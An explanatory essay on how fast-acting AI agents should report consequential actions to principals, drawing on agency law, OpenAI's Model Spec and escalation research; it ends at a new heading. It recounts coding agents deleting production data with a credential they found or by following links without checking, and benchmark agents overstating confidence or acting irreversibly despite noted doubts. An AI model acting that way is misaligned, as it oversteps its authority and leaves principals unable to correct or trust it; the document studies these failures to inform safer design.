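# What fast-acting AI agents owe slow principals in reporting consequential actions

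## What goes wrong when an agent acts faster than its principal can respond?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running commands, editing files, calling other companies' services, sending messages and making payments. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who may direct or stop it. The term comes from law and economics, where a principal is anyone who lets someone else act for them. A developer who tells a coding agent to repair a program is a principal, and so is a firm that lets an agent pay its invoices.

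Much of what an agent does, such as opening a file or running a test, needs no comment because it usually changes nothing the principal would care about. A consequential action is one whose effects matter enough that the principal would want to know about it. Some consequential actions are also irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo them, or that someone can only with great effort or expense, or only for a short time. An action's recovery window is the time during which someone can still undo its effects.

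The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classifies financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent communications as irreversible, work inside a test environment as reversible, and actions through another company's interface as conditionally reversible. This last group is harder to classify because the provider sets the terms, so the same command may be permanent one week and easy to undo the next.

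A principal can learn of an action in several ways. The execution record is the log of commands, tool calls and results, kept in a file that someone has to open. With a notification, the agent tells the principal about an action it has taken or is about to take, without asking for a decision. With a request for approval, the agent asks for a decision and waits for the answer. The general term for passing a decision up this way is escalation. A work report is the agent's own account of what it did and what resulted, normally given at the end of the job.

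Recording an action in a log doesn't ensure that anyone notices it. spikelab, a developer who writes on Substack, glanced at a code editor and saw an unfamiliar number in the sidebar. Git, the standard tool for keeping a project's history, had stopped tracking 876 files. The files were still on the disk, and the change responsible had been in Git's log all along, but nobody had been looking there.

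### Two deletions in 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had met a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The command removed a volume, roughly a virtual disk, along with the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. The newest copy that Crane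 could reach was three months old.

The agent was Cursor, a coding product running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not operate Cursor, although *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that it does.

In his post, Crane mentions no message from the agent until he asked it to explain itself. It then wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. An explanation written afterwards is weak evidence of what led to the act, but this one agrees with Crane's account that he had never asked for a deletion. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes, but more than thirty hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then, his customers had spent Saturday morning with renters at the counter and no record of who they were.

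The data came back two days after the deletion, according to Mallett. In the Railway blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company recovered the database in full, and explains why the loss had looked final. Railway held the data for 48 hours when a person deleted a volume in its dashboard, but deleted it at once when a program sent the same command through the API, the interface meant for software. A Railway employee gave the same explanation in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway also keeps off-site copies against hardware failure and natural disaster. It presumably restored PocketOS's data from those, which Crane could not have planned on.

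In the September case, the agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, did speak up. The developer described the incident in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the details now come from press accounts such as TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, which the developer called the mirror.

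Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and the other 48,218, according to the developer, to the working project. The deletion took 103 seconds. Nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss.

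The agent then told the developer, by name, to stop and read, and added the words quoted in the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *'I broke something'*. The message was frank and quick, but it came after the script had finished. The script had also damaged the project's Git folder, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer held their contents. Reddit users suggested file-recovery programs and Windows's shadow copies. Those work better the sooner writing to the disk stops, so the message may still have had some value. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable.

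Agents built on other companies' models have had similar accidents. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, most often when users gave it full access without a sandbox, which restricts the files an agent can reach. In an earlier case on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user asked the agent to clean up one project folder. It deleted files across the whole drive, and the user realised only when "permission denied" errors began to appear.

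### The timing condition

Crane's ten minutes would have been plenty under one of Railway's two rules and hopeless under the other. In general, a notification sent after an action can lead to its reversal only if

time to send + time to read + time to decide + time to undo ≤ recovery window.

The time to send runs from the action to when the agent sends the message, so it includes any delay before the agent detects that something has gone wrong. The time to read depends on the principal's habits and on what else is in the inbox. Deciding may take a moment, or the principal may first have to find the colleague who knows what the deleted thing was for.

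People tend to forget that undoing an action takes time, and a recovery window helps only someone who can work out the procedure before it closes. In July 2026, a Railway customer tried to restore a database volume they had deleted by accident, and described the attempt in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. The volume was still inside its two-day recovery window. The customer attached it to a service and Railway's tool listed it as ready, but it stayed marked for deletion and nobody could browse its contents.

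In April 2026, Railway's official recovery window for API deletions was zero, so no principal could have responded within it. A notification sent in the same second as the deletion would only have told Crane about his loss a few minutes earlier. On 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that API deletions would also stay recoverable for 48 hours. If the same agent made the same mistake now, a principal who reacted as fast as Crane did would have nearly two days left to undo the deletion. Where a provider can lengthen the window, that will often be easier than getting people to read their messages faster.

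The 48 hours apply only to the stored data. PocketOS got its database back, but the renters had already arrived at the counter on Saturday, and Crane had spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. For a business that runs on live records, it can be too late to avoid harm long before the data becomes unrecoverable.

In the September case, the script's speed was an obstacle in itself. It deleted about 540 files a second. If the agent had sent a warning with the first deletion, and the developer, already at the screen, had read it and stopped the script after 30 seconds, about 16,000 files would still have been deleted, assuming a steady pace.

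### A storage example

In a hypothetical case, an agent assigned to clear unused storage volumes from a company's cloud account deletes 20 volumes a minute. The host can restore a volume up to 60 minutes after deletion. The principal reads messages 30 minutes after they arrive, takes 5 minutes to decide and needs another 5 to restore volumes.

At the start of the run, the agent deletes a volume that one team still needs and immediately sends a notice. The principal reads the notice at minute 30, decides by minute 35, and has the volume back at minute 40, with 20 minutes to spare.

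Now let the agent save everything for a work report at the end of a two-hour run. News of that first deletion leaves at minute 120, and the earliest possible restoration would finish at minute 160, which is 100 minutes too late. The report may be accurate and complete, and it still cannot save the volume. It can save some others. A volume deleted at minute *m* waits 120 − *m* minutes for the report, so the condition becomes

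(120 − *m*) + 30 + 5 + 5 ≤ 60,

which holds only when *m* is at least 100. Of the 2,400 deletions in the run, the report comes in time for the last 400 and too late for the first 2,000. The agent need not send a separate message for every volume, though. A digest every 20 minutes would just meet the condition.

Even the immediate notice has a weakness, because the agent keeps acting while the message waits. It takes 600 more actions before the principal reads the notice, and 700 before the principal has decided what to do. This hardly matters if the first deletion was a one-off slip. But if it came from a faulty rule, such as one that treats every volume without a recent login as unused, many of those 700 deletions may be mistakes too, so a slow reader starts the repair later and has more to repair. A single command could restore all the volumes in five minutes. If each volume takes its own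 five minutes, the principal can save at most a dozen before the last window closes at minute 95.

### When a notice cannot arrive in time

This principal needs 40 minutes to read a notice, decide and restore, even if the agent sends the notice immediately. If an action's recovery window is shorter than that, a notification afterwards comes too late for the principal to undo it. Emails to customers and payments that settle instantly have recovery windows of seconds at best. The agent has to request approval before taking such actions if the principal is to have a say in them.

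Some software makers now make agents wait for human approval. Prisma's database tools, for example, block the most destructive commands when they detect that an agent is issuing them, until a human explicitly consents. Prisma doesn't think this goes far enough, and argues for systems in which nobody can start the catastrophic action at all.

Asking for approval also slows the agent down. In the storage example, each reply would take 35 minutes, long enough for the agent to have cleared 700 volumes. An agent that asked about each volume would be slower than a person doing the job by hand. Whether an action justifies the wait depends on how sure the agent is and how much harm a mistake would do.

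A request for approval may also fail to protect the principal if it leaves out what the command would affect. In both incidents the agent was wrong about this. Crane would probably still have been safe, because he had not asked for any deletion and a question about one would have alerted him. The developer in September had asked for a rebuilt mirror, so a request to delete the old one first would have sounded reasonable. He might well have agreed to it unless it also mentioned the 614 junctions and where they led.

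## Why would an AI agent owe anyone a report?

The developer in September would have needed to know about the junctions to judge a request to delete the old mirror, and only the agent could have told him. Anyone who acts through another person has the same problem, and courts have developed rules for it. The standard US summary of those rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors, published in 2006. A Restatement is not a statute, but courts often follow it.

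The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which the agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and both have agreed to this. The relationship is also fiduciary, so the agent must be loyal to the principal in everything connected with the job.

### The duty to inform

Under section 8.11 of the Restatement, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows, has reason to know or should know. The duty covers a fact if it is material to the agent's duties, or if the agent knows or has reason to know that the principal would want it. A principal can decline certain types of information. An agent also need not pass on a fact if that would violate a superior duty to someone else, such as confidentiality to another client.

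The facts an agent must report include the agent's own conduct. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, Deborah DeMott gives the example of a Yahoo chief executive who may have breached this duty by keeping the board unaware of changes to a deputy's pay. DeMott, a law professor at Duke, drafted the current Restatement of Agency as its Reporter.

The previous Restatement, from 1958, was narrower and covered only information that the agent had notice the principal would want. Under the current rule, the agent owes the principal a material fact even if the principal has given no sign of wanting it. That suits the principals of AI agents, who often can't ask about a decision because they don't know there was one to make.

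An agent can't escape the duty to report by not looking. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) describes an estate agent, Dora, who notices sawdust around a building's foundations. She knows that sawdust suggests termites, but she doesn't check further because she doesn't want to delay the sale. Dora has reason to know about the termites. If she had never visited the building, even though her job included inspecting it, she should have known about them. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed what its deletion would affect without checking. A human administrator who did the same could hardly plead ignorance, because checking was part of the job.

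Section 8.11 sets no deadline, but the reason for the duty implies one. DeMott explains that the duty supports the principal's control over the agent. A principal may give new instructions during the work and may end the agent's authority at any time. Neither power helps a principal who gets the report too late to use it. In the storage example, a report at the end of the two-hour run could contain everything the duty requires but come too late for the principal to control what the agent did to the first 2,000 volumes.

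### An extension of the principal

Some fiduciaries replace the person they serve, as when a trustee manages property for a beneficiary and decides what is best. DeMott (2015) writes in *Defining agency and its scope* that an agent instead "elongates" the principal. The principal remains in charge, and the agent has to interpret each instruction as the principal would want it interpreted when the agent acts.

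This is a demanding standard for software that works much faster than its principal reads. An instruction reflects what the principal knew when giving it. After running a few hundred commands, the agent may have learned things that would change the principal's mind. If it doesn't report them and keeps acting on its own judgement, it is in effect deciding in the principal's place.

The same account bears on what a principal's silence means. When an agent oversteps its authority, the principal can ratify the act (adopt it afterwards), but only if they know the material facts. A principal who fails to object may also widen the agent's future authority, if the agent reasonably takes the silence as consent to similar acts. But a principal learns nothing from a notification they haven't read, so an agent whose principal usually takes half an hour to open messages has no good reason to treat the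 first half hour of silence as consent.

### What silence costs the principal

Section 5.03 imputes an agent's knowledge to the principal in the principal's legal relations with third parties. If the agent knows or has reason to know a fact that is material to its duties, the law generally treats the principal as knowing it too, whether or not the agent passed it on.

DeMott illustrates the rule with Isabella, an art collector who hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Before the purchase is complete, Bernard learns that someone else has an unrecorded lien on the land, a claim that secures a debt. He buys the land without telling Isabella. Because Bernard knew of the lien, Isabella takes the land subject to it, just as she would have if she had known of it herself. If he had told her, she could have bargained for a lower price or walked away.

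Bernard may have kept quiet because he gets paid only if the sale goes through. He may also have sensed that Isabella would rather not know. Imputation removes the benefit of such an unspoken understanding, because Maisie doesn't have to prove it existed. A principal who mutes an agent's notifications is in a similar position to Isabella. Section 8.11 lets a principal decline information, but section 5.03 still charges the principal with what the agent knew.

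Imputation can also shorten the time a principal has to act. Some rights lapse unless their holder acts promptly after learning of a problem. For example, a buyer may have only a reasonable time after discovering a defect to return the goods. If a purchasing agent finds the defect on Monday but doesn't tell the buyer until Friday, a court may count that time from Monday.

An agent can't use this rule against its own principal. In *Zendejas v. Redman*, a case DeMott describes, a father hired an agent to find a horse for his son. The agent concealed the horse's history and the fact that he was also working for its seller. When the father sued, the agent argued that his own knowledge counted as the father's. The court rejected this because imputation protects only third parties. By the same reasoning, a developer of AI agents could not excuse a missing report by pointing out that the fact was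 somewhere in the execution record.

### Can software owe a duty?

All these rules concern people and organisations. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. On that view, neither section applies directly to Cursor or Claude Code. An agent's silence can still harm a company in practice. PocketOS had to face its customers over the missing bookings, though section 5.03 played no part in that.

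One response is to apply the duty to AI agents by analogy. Courts already hold that a clause disclaiming fiduciary duties does not remove them if the arrangement has the structure of agency. They have also tied disclosure to dependence. In *Martin v. Heinold Commodities*, an Illinois court held that a broker had to explain its fees to people who were not yet its clients, because the fees were complicated and those people could not find out about them elsewhere. Someone who hands a job to a coding agent depends on it at least as heavily, since the agent chooses the commands, sees the results, and may finish before the principal has looked at the screen. The law also does not require a person to be human. It treats corporations as persons, which DeMott describes as a fiction that no longer fools anyone.

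The opposing view is that a duty needs someone who can answer for breaking it, so discretion and superior information are not enough to create one. A human agent who breaches a duty may have to pay damages, hand over any gains or forfeit a commission. A program has no money and earns no commission, and its written admission of a breach compensates nobody. A program also cannot give the consent that the Restatement's definition requires. Worse, saying that the program breached a duty may draw attention away from the companies that built and deployed it.

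On this view, only developers and deployers can owe duties, and reporting is a design requirement, like brakes on a car. The law of human agency also offers some support for this position. If Isabella lets Bernard unknowingly repeat a falsehood to a buyer, the law treats Bernard as her instrument and holds her responsible for the deception, as if she had handed the buyer a catalogue she knew to be wrong. Company law likewise places duties on the people who set up information channels. *In re McDonald's Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) confirms that corporate fiduciaries can breach their duties by knowingly failing to adopt a reasonable reporting system.

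A third group of arguments holds that preventing harm matters more than reporting it. Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires an agent to act only within its actual authority, and an agent who exceeds it must make good the principal's loss. Telling the principal afterwards does not cure the breach. Technical limits are better still because they work even if nobody reads anything. A token limited to managing web domains would have saved PocketOS's database, which no report could have done. On this argument, a developer with one day to spend on safety would do better to restrict the agent's permissions than to improve its messages.

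But limits set in advance depend on how well the principal understands the system. Crane had misjudged what his token could do, and the September developer's rule about working on copies did not allow for the junctions. Reports are one way to correct such misunderstandings. They can also reveal that an instruction was mistaken, even when the agent followed it exactly.

Of the three views, the one that places duties on people and companies is the most convincing account of present law. It leaves open what the reporting feature should do. The analogy is useful there because section 8.11 gives developers a tested description of which facts to pass on and which exceptions to allow. Prevention has to come first wherever a notice would arrive too late. Elsewhere, the case for putting prevention ahead of reporting is weaker, because a report can deal with errors that nobody foresaw.

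### What OpenAI asks of its models

At least one developer, OpenAI, has written such requirements down in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added rules for agents in September 2025, after releasing ChatGPT Agent. It updated the document in October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The announcements of the last two updates mention teenage users, false premises and clarity about the model's capabilities, among other things, but no change to the rules on autonomy.

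The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires the model and the user to share an understanding of the model's scope of autonomy, which defines what sub-goals it may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause for approval. A product's design can set the scope, or the model can negotiate it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before starting, the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for completing the bookings.

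The model must then stay inside the scope even if leaving it seems to be in the user's interest. If the job can't be done within the scope, the model should tell the user and ask for approval. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because those users may start confirming everything.

OpenAI's rule requires every scope to include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. The timer limits how much an agent can do while nobody is watching only if it is short enough. In the storage example, a 20-minute timer would stop the agent after 400 deletions. A report sent then, like a digest every 20 minutes, would arrive just in time for the principal to recover the first volume deleted. If the agent sent the same report but kept working, it would have deleted 1,100 volumes by the time the principal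 decided, at minute 55. With a 24-hour timer, like the limit in the London example, it could delete 28,800. OpenAI's rule does not tie the timer's length to the recovery window.

Under OpenAI's rules on side effects, the model should keep them few, "especially irreversible ones", and prefer steps that are easy to reverse, ideally ones it can reverse itself without work from the user. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, for instance, it should suggest archiving them instead. When it plans an irreversible action, it should prepare for the plan to fail or for a sudden shutdown. OpenAI lists backups, dry runs, clear documentation of executed actions and instructions for reversing them as possible precautions.

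OpenAI's document does not apply to Anthropic's models, which were involved in both 2026 deletions, but the deletions are still good tests of its rules. The PocketOS agent's deletion would have breached almost any reasonable scope for a staging task. The September deletion of the old mirror was arguably within scope, so any protection would have had to come from the side-effect rules. A dry run that followed the same links would have listed several times as many files for deletion as the old mirror held.

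The Model Spec's duty to report is less definite than section 8.11's. In its September announcement, OpenAI wrote that the model should "minimize and disclose irreversible actions", but the rule itself lists documentation only as something precautions "may include", and it sets no deadline for telling the user about an action. A model could carefully record each deletion, with instructions for undoing it, but not show the user the record until the recovery window had closed. OpenAI also says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

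### Several principals

A commercial agent may have several principals: a model maker, a company that built the product, an employer that pays for it and an employee who types the instructions. OpenAI ranks their instructions in a "chain of command". Its own fixed rules, the root level, come first, followed by its system messages, then developers (customers who build on OpenAI's models), then users. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the chain also covers how a model fills in details by itself while controlling its effects on the world.

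The chain of command doesn't determine who should receive a report. A developer's instruction may override a user's, but the agent may have spent the user's money. The rules on scope and side effects are at the root level, so a developer cannot turn them off.

Employment is the easier case. Section 8.09 requires an agent to follow lawful instructions from the principal and from people the principal has designated. When an employee runs a coding agent at work, the employer is the principal and the employee is a designated person. Telling the employee will usually be enough, and it is quick because the employee is at the keyboard. It may not be enough if the agent has deleted another team's volume. The employee may not know what the volume was for, and each time someone forwards the message, there is less time left to restore the volume.

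A shop's customer-service agent is a harder case. It normally works only for the shop, but once a customer authorises it to cancel an order or charge a card, it also acts for the customer. Under section 8.06, someone who acts for both sides of a transaction must tell each side so. They must also disclose to each side the facts that would reasonably affect its judgement, unless that side already knows them or doesn't want them. A shop that wants to keep its margins private would object to this. Human agents normally need both sides' consent before acting for both. For an AI agent, a sensible minimum is to tell the customer promptly about anything it has done to the customer's money, orders or data, even if it keeps other information about the shop confidential.

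When an agent delegates to another agent, section 3.15 says the subagent owes duties both to the agent that appointed it and to the original principal. OpenAI similarly requires subagents to work within the same scope and to obey requests to stop. If a subagent reports a deletion only to the agent above it, and that agent doesn't pass this on until its final work report, the principal is no better off than if the subagent had reported nothing.

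Scholars have begun to study loyalty in these arrangements. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Riedl and Desai (2025) and Cheong and colleagues (2026) for work on settings that involve developers, deployers and users, but itself studies the boundary between the principal's side and everyone else.

### Principals and outsiders

Huang and colleagues had AI agents negotiate and handle disputes for a principal who had given them private information. A second model, which had not seen that information, tried to reconstruct it from the agent's replies. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 revealed the user's budget and lease constraints. The researchers then trained smaller models with a reward that rose with task progress and fell with leakage. In single exchanges, this training reduced leakage from the eight-billion-parameter models by 31 to 44 percentage points. The reward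 had no term for keeping the principal informed, so the result shows only that training can make an agent reveal less private information to outsiders.

A good agent has to be open with its principal and discreet with everyone else. Section 8.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency forbids an agent to communicate the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. An agent that reports to its principal gives the principal more control over what happens next, while one that reports to the police, a regulator or a journalist without authorisation takes that decision away from the principal.

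OpenAI's root-level rule "No other objectives" forbids the model to make enforcing laws or morality a goal of its own, and gives whistleblowing as an example. The model may still object to what its principal is doing. The rule also doesn't treat every message to an outsider as whistleblowing. A bank could instruct an agent to send its regulator the reports that the law requires, and the agent would then be carrying out the bank's decision.

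The restriction has a drawback when the principal is the wrongdoer, because a report to that person does nothing for the victim. OpenAI leaves such cases to people. It monitors use of its models automatically and, after human review, may refer cases to law enforcement if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. A good argument for this is that a mistaken report to the principal is easier to reverse than one to the police. If an agent wrongly tells its principal that a payment looks fraudulent, the principal loses a few minutes checking. If it sends the same accusation to the police, it can't undo the report, and the person it accuses may suffer the consequences.

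## When should an agent stop and ask, and what should it do while it waits?

Every question takes some of the principal's time, whether or not the agent needed to ask it. A wrong action does harm only when it happens, but then it may do a lot. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, turn this trade-off into a rule. Let c_l be the cost of asking, mainly the principal's time, and c_w the larger cost of a wrong action. A correct action costs nothing. If the agent's chance of being right is p, acting without asking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, so asking is cheaper when

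c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, or equivalently p < 1 − c_l / c_w.

The agent should ask when its confidence is below the escalation threshold, 1 − c_l / c_w. The threshold depends only on the ratio of c_l to c_w. If a mistake is four times as bad as a question, the threshold is 75%, and if it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 99%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also work out what happens when an agent misjudges its chance of being right. If an agent with a threshold of 75% overestimates that chance by 10 percentage points, it acts whenever its true chance is above 65%. An agent that underestimates its chance asks too often. In both cases, the expected loss rises with the size of the error.

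### How eight models decided

To find out when models escalate by default, the two researchers gave eight models cases from records of human decisions. Each model had to predict, for example, whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, or which of two films a viewer would prefer. As a hint, the researchers gave it the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases. The model made its prediction, then chose either to implement it or to escalate. By varying the accuracy in the hint, the researchers could estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time.

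| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio for which it would be right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

If the fitted line is right, the last two would escalate more than half the time even with a perfect hint. Nobody had told the models how serious a mistake would be, so none of the other thresholds is wrong in itself. For a cost ratio of four, GPT-5-mini would be 22 points below the optimum and Llama 4 Maverick 17 points above it. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted the result. A company that replaces one model with another may therefore get far more or far fewer questions without changing its instructions.

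The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. Qwen3.5-9B had made the better choice by that measure in 62.0% of cases, and telling it this raised the figure only to 63.9%. Letting it reason at length didn't help alone either, but doing both raised the figure to 78.8%. With both, GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1%.

Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked solutions that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, and compared the result with 1. The trained model chose almost perfectly, even on the film task, which was not in its training data. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of four it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned the arithmetic but still couldn't estimate its own accuracy, which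 it would need to do in most real work because nobody supplies a hint.

### Putting prices on a deletion

In the storage example, suppose asking about one volume costs the principal $20 in interrupted work, and deleting a volume somebody needs costs $2,000 if nobody can restore it. The threshold is 1 − 20/2,000 = 0.99, so the agent should delete a volume without asking only if it is at least 99% sure nobody needs it.

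But the host can restore volumes for an hour. Suppose the principal catches 90% of wrong deletions within that time, and undoing each one costs $100. The expected cost of a wrong deletion is then

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 2,000 = $290,

and the threshold falls to 1 − 20/290, or about 0.93. An agent that is 95% sure about each of its 2,400 volumes should now go ahead. It will make about 120 wrong deletions, costing $34,800 in all, whereas asking about every volume would cost $48,000. Without the recovery window, the same errors would cost $240,000.

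The 90% figure depends on the agent reporting promptly. If it saves everything for a work report at the end of the two-hour run, only a sixth of the deletions will still be recoverable when the report takes effect. The principal then catches at most 15% of the errors in time, which raises the average cost of a wrong deletion to $1,715 and the threshold back to 0.988. An agent that reports at once can therefore justifiably do more without asking.

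Delay lowers the threshold. Each answer takes 35 minutes, so if an idle agent costs $1 a minute, a question costs $55 in all and the threshold drops to 1 − 55/290, or about 0.81. If the delay cost $270, asking would be as expensive as a wrong deletion and the agent would never ask. The formula is risky to use because a deployer in a hurry can justify almost any action by putting a high enough price on waiting.

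The formula also treats each decision separately, although many of an agent's decisions depend on one assumption. Suppose the agent assumes that any volume without a login for 90 days is unused, and will delete 200 volumes that people need if this rule is wrong. At $290 each, that mistake would cost $58,000, so the threshold for checking the assumption is above 0.999. Asking one $20 question about the rule is nearly always worthwhile, even when asking 2,400 questions about individual volumes is not.

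### Asking partway through a job

An agent learns more as it works, so the best moment to ask may come later than the moment when it first has doubts. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies this with a small model that can hand a task to a stronger model while it is still writing its answer. Comparing only two options, handing over now or finishing alone, gives a threshold at step t of

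q − γ/L + (T − t) × κ/L.

Here q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ the penalty for handing over, L the penalty for a wrong answer, κ the penalty for one more step, and T the total number of steps. At the last step the final term disappears, and if the stronger model is always right, the rest reduces to 1 − γ/L, the same rule as in *Act or Escalate?*

The agent can also take one more step and then reconsider. Shaikh proves that, on average, another step doesn't change a well-calibrated estimate, but the step can still be worth taking because the new evidence may show whether the small model needs help. To find the best policy, Shaikh works backwards from the last step, checking at each one whether handing over costs less than continuing and choosing well later. This gives each step its own threshold for handing over. The thresholds can rise or fall as work proceeds, depending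 on whether the evidence is worth more than the steps cost.

In a 40-step simulation, the two-option formula started with a threshold of 0.83 while the small model started with a 60% chance of success, so the formula handed over 62% of the tasks at the first step. The thresholds computed backwards from the last step stayed below 0.1 until the end, then jumped to 0.75. This policy got 96.0% of answers right, against 93.4% for the two-option formula, and used less computation. Shaikh also tried the idea on 257 programming tasks, where handing over early raised accuracy from 62.3% to 74.7% with about the same amount of computation. That trial used one fixed threshold, so nobody has yet tested the changing thresholds on a real model.

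Unlike Shaikh's stronger model, a person takes about 35 minutes to reply, and an agent with tools can do damage before it finishes its task. For such an agent, the step before an irreversible action corresponds to the last step in the simulation. Until then, it can keep looking things up as long as this changes nothing. But if it can already see that no file or search will answer its question, it should ask immediately, because the wait for a reply starts only when the message is sent.

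Agents often get this order wrong. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe models asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The models cancel first, then discover that there is no suitable seat, and then tell the user. The benchmark pairs each ordinary task with a nearly identical one that contains a reason to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step also limits every later correction. Cancelling the flight, for example, rules out trips the user could otherwise have taken.

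### Can the agent supply the numbers?

The threshold depends on the agent's estimate of its own accuracy, and those estimates are poor. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult software repairs. A second copy of the same model inspected each repair and estimated the chance that it was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the repairs were correct. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. If the agent in the storage example overestimated its accuracy by 38 points, as GPT-5.2-Codex did, a threshold of 0.93 would let it delete anything it had more than a 55% chance of being right about. Errors this large would defeat the rule, though newer models have replaced all three, and one deletion may be easier to judge than a repair across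 several files.

Drops in the estimates during the work were no better a guide. The estimates fell during 97% of Claude's repairs, and on average they fell slightly further for repairs that succeeded than for those that failed. Shaikh's method depends on estimates falling mainly for the failures. When Shaikh's simulation included failures that looked like successes, accuracy fell and the small model asked for help less often.

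Developers can correct a consistent bias by comparing past estimates with results. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this after finding that agents' stated confidence can rank their decisions but overstates their success rate. Kaddour and colleagues could remove nearly all of the bias this way for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the ranking was still weak. A successful repair got a higher estimate than a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The corrected estimates would reflect the agent's overall failure rate of about two in three, but would give little indication of which repairs had failed.

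Some agents notice a problem and carry on anyway. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential facts from programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking about them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the facts, but 39.3% when it had to ask for the missing ones. On the programming tasks, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. In many of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer. Training a smaller model with a reward for useful questions and a small penalty for useless ones improved both its questions and its results, including on the type of task it hadn't trained on.

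The agent also has to estimate the harm a mistake would cause. The PocketOS agent believed that its deletion would affect only a test environment. If it had estimated the cost of a mistake there at $30 and the cost of a question at $20, it would have needed only 33% confidence to act without asking, and the calculation would have favored going ahead.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that doesn't use probabilities. Every action rests on claims, such as that only one reservation matches the customer's name. The agent may act if it has seen that each claim holds, if the user has settled the matter, or if it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The PocketOS deletion rested on the claim that the volume belonged to staging, which the agent had neither checked nor asked about.

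In one study, a search returned one matching record and stated that there were two. Across 36 older models, agents went ahead with an irreversible action on the record they could see in 54% of runs, compared with 20% when the search listed both records. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, opened the second record every time and never took the action. But their caution depended on the search revealing that a second record existed. When it returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, they acted in at least 93% of runs.

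When Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible for 13 of the older models, the ones that had held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted after seeing the count, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs, even though telling the user is what justifies acting more freely when an action is reversible.

### Lists of actions that always need approval

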